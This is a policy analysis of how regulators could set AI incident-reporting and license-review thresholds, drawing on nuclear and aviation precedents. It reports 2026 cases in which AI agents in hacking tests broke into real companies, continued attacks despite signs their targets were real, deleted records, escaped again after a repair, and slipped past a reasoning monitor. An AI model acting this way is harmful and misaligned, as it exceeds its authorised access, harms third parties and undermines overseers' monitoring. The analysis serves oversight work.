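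Suppose a review would cost the developer $5 million and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden incident. For hiding the incident to cost more on average than reporting it, the penalty for concealment must exceed $20 million, because 0.2 × ($5 million + $20 million) = $5 million. California's maximum of $1 million would be far too low. The $2 million a day in Moran's bill would reach $20 million in ten days, and the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day would reach it in twenty, if a court imposed the maximum.

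The penalty would have to be larger if nobody outside the company is likely to notice the incident. Hugging Face could detect an intrusion into its own servers, but no outsider would see that a developer had switched off its monitoring for a week. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $495 million. A court would be reluctant to impose that for hiding an event that had hurt nobody, so the threat would not be very credible. For internal incidents, raising the chance of discovery through inspections and protected whistleblowers would be more effective.

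The FRONTIER Act is weak on whistleblowers. Its July text would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident, so ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says whistleblowers have no avenue to report violations. But the channel does not expressly cover other violations, such as a false statement to an assessor. The bill also does not protect employees from being fired for using the channel, so an engineer who reported that monitoring was off would be taking a considerable risk.

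Daily penalties may also discourage late confessions. A developer that had hidden an incident for 200 days would owe up to $400 million under Moran's bill, so its managers might decide to keep hiding it. The bill requires the secretary to consider good faith when setting a penalty, which may help somewhat. A firmer rule would cap the penalty for a late but voluntary report well below the penalty for a concealed incident that someone else discovers.

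Heavier sanctions for concealment would give developers another reason not to look for incidents, so the sanctions must also cover failure to run required monitoring.

### Separate channels and credit for reporting

A regulator could have a neutral body receive the reports, as NASA does for aviation, and give a separate office the power to punish. This would suit reports from individual engineers, who could describe a near miss without exposing themselves or their colleagues to discipline.

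Anonymous reporting through a neutral body, as NASA does for pilots, would work less well for AI companies. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Almost anyone in the industry could identify the company from a report that agents had escaped from a hacking test through a package service. Completely separating reports from enforcement would also keep the most important facts from the officials deciding whether the license was still justified. The neutral body would have to tell those officials if it learned that a developer could not stop its own agents.

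It seems better to restrict what a report can be used for than who can read it. The regulator could use every report to deal with an immediate danger, warn other developers, open a review and change license conditions. It would not fine the developer for the incident itself if the developer reported it promptly and completely, had not deliberately broken the rules, and fixed the cause. The developer would lose this protection if the same cause led to another incident after the developer claimed to have fixed it. The regulator could still punish false statements and failures to report in every case.

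Developers will object that a review can hurt them more than a fine. News of a review might wipe out billions of dollars in market value for a company that depends on investors' confidence. The regulator could reduce this harm by keeping a review confidential at first where securities law allows, setting a deadline for it, and giving a developer that reported promptly the first chance to propose new license conditions. But it should not promise to overlook the facts, because a license that stays in force only because the regulator may not use what it knows gives the public false assurance.

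Developers also should not be able to avoid a review by staying silent. The regulator should apply the same test to an event whether the developer reported it or an inspector found it, but deliberate concealment should be a separate ground for review. In the Medicare case, a prompt report in June might have led to a few questions about how the agent got out. Evidence that managers had known in June and kept quiet until September would justify a review even if the agent had read only one harmless file.

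## When should one developer's incident lead to a review of all?

An incident report usually concerns one developer, but that developer's competitors may use the same software, hire the same testing company or train models that misbehave in the same way. If the regulator questioned only the developer that reported, the fault could remain at the others. Nuclear and aviation regulators have procedures for dealing with faults that several companies may share. AI developers had to improvise in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face breach.

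### How the NRC questions other plants

The NRC has five main ways to apply the lessons of an event at one plant to other plants, and most of them are much less severe than a license review.

| Tool | What the NRC does | Must the operator respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Describes an event that other operators should know about | No |
| Generic letter | Requests information or action on a less urgent matter | Usually, in writing |
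| Bulletin | Requests information or action on an urgent matter | Yes, in writing |
| Demand under 10 CFR 50.54(f) | Requires answers under oath that may affect the license | Yes |
| Order | Changes what the operator must do | Yes, though it can ask for a hearing |

An operator can decline the action the NRC requests in a bulletin, but it still has to respond and explain what it will do instead.

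The NRC used the first of these tools, an information notice, to describe the damage at Davis-Besse to other operators on March 12, 2002, within about a week of the discovery of the corroded reactor lid. On March 18 it sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 US pressurized water reactors, the type used at Davis-Besse. The operators had 15 days to describe the condition of their lids and explain why they believed they were meeting the rules, and 60 days to report how they looked for boric acid leaks in the rest of the cooling system.

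Inspections found no comparable cavity at other plants, which suggested that much of the problem lay in how FirstEnergy had run Davis-Besse. But cracked nozzles were more common, and in February 2003 the NRC ordered regular lid inspections at all these reactors, with more frequent ones where cracking was more likely.

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011 involved no US licensee, but most of the plant's reactors had the same type of containment as 23 American ones. The NRC sent an information notice within a week and a bulletin in May. It also gave a task force of senior staff 90 days to examine whether the agency's rules were adequate. In July the task force reported that US plants posed no imminent risk and could keep running, but made 12 recommendations.

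On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders, each to the plants that needed it. Two went to every operating plant and covered equipment for coping with a long loss of power and instruments for monitoring spent fuel pools. The third, on venting the containment, went only to the 31 reactors with the Fukushima type of containment or a similar one. The NRC also used 50.54(f) that day to make all operators reassess their earthquake and flood risks.

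The backfit rule limits what the NRC can impose after such a review. A new requirement for an existing plant must normally increase safety substantially, and by enough to justify its cost, unless the plant needs it for adequate protection.

The NRC took a year after the accident to issue orders, which would be too slow for AI. Its early steps are a better guide because they took days or weeks and did not require it to accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

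### The 737 MAX and shared designs

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to operators, when it finds an unsafe condition in an aviation product and the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The FAA can do this without proof that a particular airline did anything wrong.

The test does not specify how much evidence the regulator needs. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected design could lead to about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

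An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, largely because two nearly new 737 MAXs had crashed soon after takeoff. The EU followed on March 12. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on March 13, citing satellite data and crash-site evidence that linked the two crashes.

The FAA's two-day delay caused no further crash, so its more serious mistake was leaving the fleet flying after the first crash. The FAA already knew that every 737 MAX had the same software, and its analysts had estimated the danger.

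Copies of one AI model share a design, much as these aircraft did, so a flaw in the model affects everyone who uses it. Two developers' models do not share a design. But FAA directives also cover engines and other parts, which may come from a supplier that serves several manufacturers. What happened in AI in 2026 is closer to this case of a shared supplier.

### What the developers found in summer 2026

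OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had breached Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching for similar cases among its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and stopped all such tests on the first day. By the second day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April:

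- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- A research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

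Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed anything.

All three incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses models for several developers. Anthropic informed Irregular on July 27. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that Irregular contacted it on July 29 about a model that, in the same testing environment, had broken into a real website. Meta confirmed a similar case on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

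Google confirmed its own incidents only on September 18, after an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May by guessing a password or finding publicly posted credentials. Irregular said it had told all the affected developers in late July. Google felt the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

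| Developer | How it learned | What its models did | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, prompted by OpenAI's announcement | Four incidents, the oldest from January | July 30; the fourth incident in September |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on July 29 | Broke into one website; no date given | August 4 |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July | Broke into one company; no date given | August 5 |
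| Google | Irregular told it in late July | Entered three companies in May | September 18 |

Only Anthropic says that OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. That search probably led to the other discoveries, since Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. The warning therefore travelled from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Irregular and back to Irregular's other customers, in little more than a week. It spread quickly even though no law appears to have required it, but this depended on Anthropic deciding to search.

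Anthropic's first search also missed a case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

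### Did the incidents have one cause?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, whose fictional company turned out to share its name with a real website. Irregular says all the later disclosures concern the same issue that Anthropic disclosed on July 30. However, Anthropic describes three different scenarios, only one of which involved a shared name.

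The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the intrusions had more than one contributing cause. In every Anthropic case, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. OpenAI describes the same combination. Closing the connection would have prevented all of these intrusions, while choosing another company name would have prevented only some.

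A regulator should treat the intrusions as one failure at a supplier, because they meet the test suggested earlier for grouping incidents: one repair would have prevented them all. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, similarly argues that four developers separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models, but one badly configured environment is a question of managing suppliers. It would be unfair to count the intrusions as four independent signs that frontier developers cannot contain their agents.

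But the open connection only partly explains the incidents. In July, Anthropic attributed them mainly to an operational failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, the company had changed its mind, and it now thinks its models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued their task recklessly.

Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the run and changing what the model saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The lower rate is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about it because the newer models had correctly said that their environment was simulated.

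Anthropic also reran parts of the July incident in which the research model had stopped on its own after realizing that its target was real. In the reruns, the model usually continued the attack, which makes the original stop less reassuring. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, which may reflect better training, but three cases are too few to tell.

Irregular argues that its incident reveals little about any particular model because the website was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken in. This is a good argument about hacking skill, but it leaves open whether a model should have attacked a company it had reason to think was real.

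There were probably two common causes. The developers have confirmed that they shared a supplier, and their models may also share a tendency to continue a task despite warning signs. The evidence for this tendency comes mostly from one developer's models. A regulator could check whether other developers' models share it by having outside testers run the same exercise on every licensed developer's models. No such comparison appears to be public, although Irregular must have many records of different developers' models attempting the same scenario.

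Repairing Irregular's environment would not have prevented two other incidents that summer, which had different causes. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, not through an open connection. The UK AI Security Institute recorded its nineteen unsanctioned events while testing agents that it had deliberately given internet access.

But the institute's tests included a small example of one developer's incident contributing to another's. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. A regulator examining the two developers separately might have missed the connection.

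### What voluntary disclosure cannot show

The public accounts differ greatly in how much detail they give. Anthropic published a long technical analysis and the record of the Mythos 5 attack. The radio reporter Huo described Meta's statement as "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026). Osmonbekov reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that Meta had promised a full retrospective, but none seems to have appeared. Google did not identify the version of Gemini or the companies it broke into, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

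Comparing incident counts would be unfair to Anthropic. It disclosed four incidents and OpenAI disclosed one from Irregular's tests, but Anthropic also described a much larger search. A developer that has not searched for incidents may have had more of them than one that has.

A developer that searches honestly and finds no incidents may still have models as prone to them as other developers' models. Irregular puts the rate of these incidents at under 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer that had run 5,000 simulations would have a 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 61%, chance of seeing none.

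Early accounts also leave things out. The July post does not mention that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which Anthropic reported in its September assessment. Irregular's account names none of its customers, so outsiders cannot check whether every developer that used the affected tests has come forward.

### Four tests for an industry-wide review

A regulator could use four tests to decide which other developers to question after an incident.

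An incident meets the **same failure mode** test if engineers at another developer, after reading about it, would need to check something before ruling it out at their own company. This test is looser than the one-repair test for grouping incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, every developer that ran hacking tests without live monitoring would have needed its own repair, but the regulator could have asked them all the same question.

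A shared supplier or test setup is usually the strongest link between developers and the easiest to confirm, because contracts and invoices record it. The regulator should write to the supplier first and ask for a list of affected customers. If AI suppliers had a duty like the one in the NRC's Part 21, the supplier Irregular would have had to notify the regulator within two days of confirming the problem.

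Regulators should judge whether other developers' models are comparable by the capabilities the incident required, not by the most capable model on the market. Claude broke into its victims' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, that many smaller developers' models could also use. Far fewer models could have found the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited.

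A more severe incident justifies a shorter deadline and a search across more developers. If the harm is grave enough, the regulator should question all developers before it knows whether they share the cause, as the NRC did with nuclear operators after Fukushima.

In most cases, it seems reasonable for the regulator to request information from every licensed developer that shares the failure mode or the supplier and has models capable of repeating the incident. The regulator would then review the licenses of only those developers whose answers revealed the fault, failed to rule it out or arrived late without a good reason.

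Suppose such a system had existed on July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement. The Hugging Face breach did not involve Irregular, so the supplier test would not yet have applied. But the breach was serious, and the other developers ran similar tests on models of similar ability. The regulator could have given them a week to find out whether any agent had reached the internet during a hacking test since January, and 60 days for a fuller search. A week seems realistic, since Anthropic found its first three incidents in two days. The 60 days would have allowed time to find the January case. The regulator would also have learned of Google's incidents by late July or early August, well before the newspaper investigation.

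As part of the fuller answer, the regulator could require every developer to run its own monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 attack, which is public, and report the result. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring tools, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the attack because the model's reasoning led the tool to treat everything as simulated.

If the supplier's environment was still unsafe, the regulator could order all the supplier's customers to pause tests there until someone had verified that the connection was closed. This pause would resemble grounding one type of aircraft, and would not affect the developers' licenses or other work.

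### Objections

If there were six licensed developers, reviewing them all would cost $30 million, using the earlier invented figure of $5 million per review. Suppose the regulator instead sent each developer a request for information first, each answer cost the developer $200,000, and two of the six answers raised enough doubt for a full review. The total would be $11.2 million, with $1.2 million for the answers and $10 million for the reviews. The saving would disappear if the regulator sent requests after every minor incident, so for most minor incidents it should send notices that need no answer.

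If a regulator pushed every developer to cut off internet access during safety tests, the tests might be safer to run but worse at detecting what a model could do in a criminal's hands. Irregular has cut off access entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor, although its own account describes controlled access as sometimes critical for a realistic test. The regulator should therefore require developers to show that their tests are contained, and let them choose how.

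Developers with good safeguards would also complain about being reviewed because of a competitor's failure. Anthropic would have some reason to complain, since it searched voluntarily and then appeared in the news with the most incidents. However, a careful developer should find a request easier to answer because it already has the records. The regulator could also accept a recent search in place of a new one, and it should not judge a developer that finds and reports an incident when asked to be less safe than a competitor that reports nothing.

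Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. Developers that discussed an incident might also exchange release dates or plans for new models, and a joint decision to delay a release could look like an agreement not to compete. Sharing technical warnings carries less risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

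In an industry-wide review, each developer would answer the regulator separately, without having to negotiate with the others. The regulator would then publish the technical cause without commercial details. A legal duty to answer would also override confidentiality clauses in suppliers' contracts. Irregular says it delayed its account until its customers had commented, which was considerate to them but kept useful information from everyone else.

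Finally, if OpenAI alone had to stop testing for a month, its customers might move to a rival with the same unsafe setup. A request to all developers would reduce the rival's advantage, because any other developer with the fault would also have to stop. A rival that could show it did not share the fault might still win customers, but that would be fair.

A developer under review might also exaggerate how common its problem was to involve its competitors. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta citing the incidents as evidence of serious problems with "the industry's testing norms". That was a fair reason to question the whole industry, but the regulator would still need evidence about each company before reopening that company's license.

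## How do the thresholds compare when the same incidents are put through them?

A regulator can question the rest of the industry only about incidents it knows of, and which incidents it learns of depends heavily on how the reporting law is worded. The table compares the four AI laws and bills with the rules for US nuclear plants and EU financial firms. The FRONTIER Act entries describe the July 2026 version, without Representative Trahan's November revisions.

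| Instrument | Harm required? | Near misses covered? | Aggregation | First deadline | Strongest consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, except for deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | No | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes under the Act; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Not for reports, but they can oblige signatories to reassess their safety framework | No | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Removal of the model from the EU market; a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
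| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | Yes, if only luck prevented serious harm | No, but the commerce secretary could add it | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | $2 million a day, only for breaking the reporting rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Not for exposed weights, loss of control or deception | No separate category | No | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | Suspension of a model; prison for willfully breaking the order |
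| NRC rules | No | Yes, including faults that could have disabled a safety function | Yes, if one cause disables several systems | 1 hour | Revocation of the license |
| DORA | Usually some effect on clients, services or data, but an intrusion can be enough | Generally no | Yes, for repeated incidents with the same cause within six months | 4 hours after classification, and at most 24 hours after awareness | An order to stop a practice; banking law also lets supervisors withdraw a bank's license |

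Nuclear and financial regulators both count related events together, but none of the four AI instruments does. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest, since the House text lets the commerce secretary make a "combination of circumstances" reportable if it relates to serious harm. The secretary could therefore write an aggregation rule without a new law. Moran's bill has the broadest trigger of the four, but like SB 53 it gives the government no power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would give the government that power but would probably produce fewer reports.

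DORA's special rule for intrusions applies only if the access was malicious, and a victim may not know whether it was. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A bank in the same position would probably have reported a malicious intrusion on the first day and learned later that it might not have been malicious.

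### Five events under four sets of rules

This comparison assumes that all four AI instruments were in force when each of five events happened, and that the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice. Four of the events are real. In the fifth, which is invented, an intruder copies a frontier model's complete weights to an outside server on a Monday. The developer discovers the transfer on Thursday and cannot tell who has the copy. Nobody has seen it in use.

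Officials have ruled on only one of the twenty answers below. Mission Local reported that California's emergency agency decided SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The other nineteen are interpretations of the thresholds' wording, and a regulator or court could reject them.

| Is a report required? | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
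| Hugging Face breach | No (official ruling) | Probably | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Medicare portal breach | Almost certainly not | Probably under the Code; doubtful under the Act alone | Yes | Uncertain |
| 2025 espionage campaign | No | Yes under the Code; uncertain under the Act alone | Probably | Probably not |
| Invented theft of weights | No | Yes under the Code; doubtful under the Act alone | Yes | Yes |
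| Continuing psychological harm | Almost certainly not | For some individual cases; unclear for the overall pattern | No | Probably not |

In California, the hardest requirement for the Hugging Face breach to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". In Europe, the main doubt is whether the exemption for research and testing covers an escape. Herbosch thinks the breach was reportable, and the Code's five-day category for cyberattacks supports that view, but the Commission does not appear to have settled the question.

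Under Moran's bill, the breach fits the phrase "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". OpenAI could invoke the exception for behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit, since it designed the test to elicit hacking. It could add that its models hack far less under ChatGPT's normal instructions. But the exception applies only if the model is not in production use, and some of the agents were copies of a public model. Whether the breach qualifies under the FRONTIER Act depends on the undefined term "loss of control". OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had kept control, because the agents found a new route to the internet within a day of returning to work.

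The Medicare breach had minor direct effects, so SB 53 could apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. No public evidence suggests that it did. Moran's bill would require a report because the agent gained unauthorized access. The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply because if OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any time, it could say it never lost control.

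Where an incident happens may also affect whether it counts under the EU rules. The AI Act's item on fundamental rights covers only obligations under EU law, which may not protect records held in Australia. But Article 55 does not specify where a serious incident must happen, so the Code's category for cyberattacks could still apply.

The espionage campaign doesn't fit California's deception category, because people deceived the model and the model did not deceive Anthropic. The campaign also caused no known deaths or losses on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to California's list of dangerous assistance but requires harm on the same scale. Anthropic arguably lost control of who was using Claude, but that is a strained reading of "loss of control" because the operators were directing the model.

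Moran's bill would probably require a report on the campaign because the bill covers capabilities that could materially accelerate cyberattacks, and a campaign against roughly 30 organizations is good evidence of such a capability. The break-ins alone would probably not require a report, since the bill lists unauthorized access among the ways a model might escape human control, and Claude was doing what its operators asked. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have to report the campaign if it had already reported the capability, but the duty to send supplemental reports when material information becomes available suggests that it would.

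The Code would require a report on the campaign within five days, but the AI Act alone might not. Gomez and colleagues describe the targets as critical national infrastructure, but spies usually copy data and leave the systems running, so the Act's item on serious and irreversible disruption would not apply. Stealing personal data might infringe fundamental-rights obligations, depending on where the victims were.

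The four instruments differ most clearly on the stolen weights. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) covers a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the developer would not have to report it. The FRONTIER Act would require a report by Sunday, the Code by the following Tuesday and Moran's bill by the following Thursday. The FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill leave little doubt that the theft must be reported, but a developer that had not signed the Code could argue that a copied file is not "serious harm to property" under the AI Act.

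Continuing psychological harm fits none of the American texts well. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk by harm from "a single incident" involving a weapon, a cyberattack or other serious crime, or an escape from control. A distressing conversation normally involves none of these. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot that acted against its safety training and contributed to a suicide was out of its developer's control, but that seems strained.

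The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), but its July text restores the requirement. Without the requirement, a regulator could add up the harm from many events, although each would probably still have to involve the listed kinds of conduct.

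The EU rules cover harm to individual users better, because they include a death or serious harm to health that a model causes "directly or indirectly". However, Gomez and colleagues note that developers have no measurable level at which harm to health becomes serious. Sidhu and colleagues' list of unsolved questions includes how to count one model's harm when it is spread across many people. A developer might therefore report one death but not a rise in distress among thousands of users.

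### Rating the severity of an incident

Severity scales grade incidents instead of giving only a yes or no. Gomez and colleagues used a five-level scale in their test. They also cite severity scales in the MIT AI Risk Repository and a 2025 proposal by Nguyen that distinguishes AI incidents from emergencies and crises. The International Nuclear Event Scale has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. No AI regulator appears to have adopted an equivalent.

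The nuclear scale rates an event separately for its effects on people and the environment, for the loss of radiological barriers, and for weakened safety provisions, then uses the highest rating. AI regulators could usefully copy this method. The stolen weights could then rate highly as a lost safeguard, whereas they would be at the bottom of a scale based only on harm. But the method would not help with psychological harm, which Gomez and colleagues rated no higher than level 3 in any category.

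Gomez and colleagues suggest correcting such cases differently, by raising the severity when the people affected are especially vulnerable. For example, a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to a user who already has psychosis. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, so they would have some of the data this requires.

Gomez and colleagues support acting on events such as stolen weights without waiting for a severity rating. They justify acting before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the event and its results. A theft leaves little time, and the developer can't see what the thief does with the copy. Whether severe harm is likely depends on who the thief is. The developer may never find that out, which seems a reason to investigate rather than wait.

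### A response in four steps

A regulator could grade its response instead of the harm. One option would have these steps:

| Step | What happens | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer sends a short notice, and the regulator looks for patterns | A safeguard failed while an independent backup was working; criminals misused the model in a way the license had allowed for |
| Request for information | The developer answers specific questions within ten days | An agent entered an outside system without permission; only luck prevented serious harm; a measured harm rose above its level at licensing |
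| Mandatory license review | The regulator must re-examine the license, though it may leave it unchanged | Someone copied a model's complete weights; a safeguard that supported the license failed with no backup; a problem returned after an attempted repair; managers concealed an incident |
| Suspension while the review runs | The developer stops the dangerous activity | The developer cannot stop its agents, or cannot show that it has closed the route they used |

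Parts of this scheme have precedents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft Great American AI Act would have let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation order extra audits after a critical safety incident. Gomez and colleagues' test includes a lower "alert" level, and the EU's AI Office already sends requests for information.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that would suit such a request, including whether the developer had seen similar incidents before, whether any harm is continuing, and what safeguards it will put in place before restarting testing. If the answers were poor, the regulator could move to a license review.

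The Hugging Face breach would have reached the last step. The agents escaped again after OpenAI's repair, which would make a review mandatory, and on July 19 they were attacking OpenAI's own network. The Medicare breach would lead to questions, and to a review if managers had concealed it. The espionage campaign would also lead to questions, mainly about why the operators' cover story worked. The theft would go straight to a review. The developer would send the regulator regular measurements of psychological harm, and the regulator would ask questions if the rate rose.

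A suspension should be as narrow as the danger allows. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a good model, although their threshold of imminent catastrophic risk is too high for most incidents. Under the U.S. House text, an order may cover one use of a model, or apply only while a named safeguard is missing. The order must include the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it. In July, a regulator with this power could have stopped hacking tests that lacked live monitoring without shutting down ChatGPT. Orders would normally also cover fine-tuned versions, so a developer could not avoid an order by slightly altering the model.

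After a model is stolen, suspending the developer's own use of it would achieve little, because the thief would still have a copy. It would make more sense to shut down whatever let the thief in, such as a storage system that also held a newer model.

If Congress passed both a licensing law and the FRONTIER Act, it would have to reconcile the powers they grant. Rep. Trahan's office describes emergency orders as the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore challenge a suspension a licensing agency imposed on those grounds.

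### Would a single threshold work better?

If California's definition were also the review trigger, none of the five events would lead to a license review. But defenders of narrow laws prefer one high threshold because it is easier to understand and saves developers and regulators time on minor events.

That is arguably the right result for the Medicare breach, if OpenAI had reported it promptly. It is also defensible for the espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected and stopped itself. It is hard to defend for the Hugging Face breach, because staff let the run continue after an alert. It is plainly wrong for the stolen weights, because the regulator would learn of a failed safeguard only after someone was hurt, if at all. It would also give the regulator no information about psychological harm.

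A single threshold low enough to catch all five events would instead trigger too many reviews. Five reviews would cost $25 million at the earlier invented figure of $5 million each. If only the Hugging Face breach and the theft led to reviews, and the other three events led to requests costing $200,000 each, the total would be $10.6 million.

The graded scheme has weaknesses too. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the staff who saw the June alert didn't recognize how serious it was and might not have sent a notice. Its rule on outside systems would treat an agent that opened one harmless Medicare page the same as one that read thousands of medical records, at least until the developer answered. If every successful misuse led to questions, the developer of a popular model might be answering them constantly. The rule on stolen weights would force a review even if the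 stolen model was obsolete and weaker than free ones.

The scheme is weakest on psychological harm. Without agreed measurements and limits, the developer might send figures for years without the regulator ever acting on them. That would be only slightly better than a threshold that ignored the harm.

Four steps also create more boundaries to argue about, and a regulator would face pressure to choose a higher step after a widely publicized incident. The single threshold is better on both points. But disputes over the lower steps should usually be short, because a developer has much less to lose from answering questions than from a license review.
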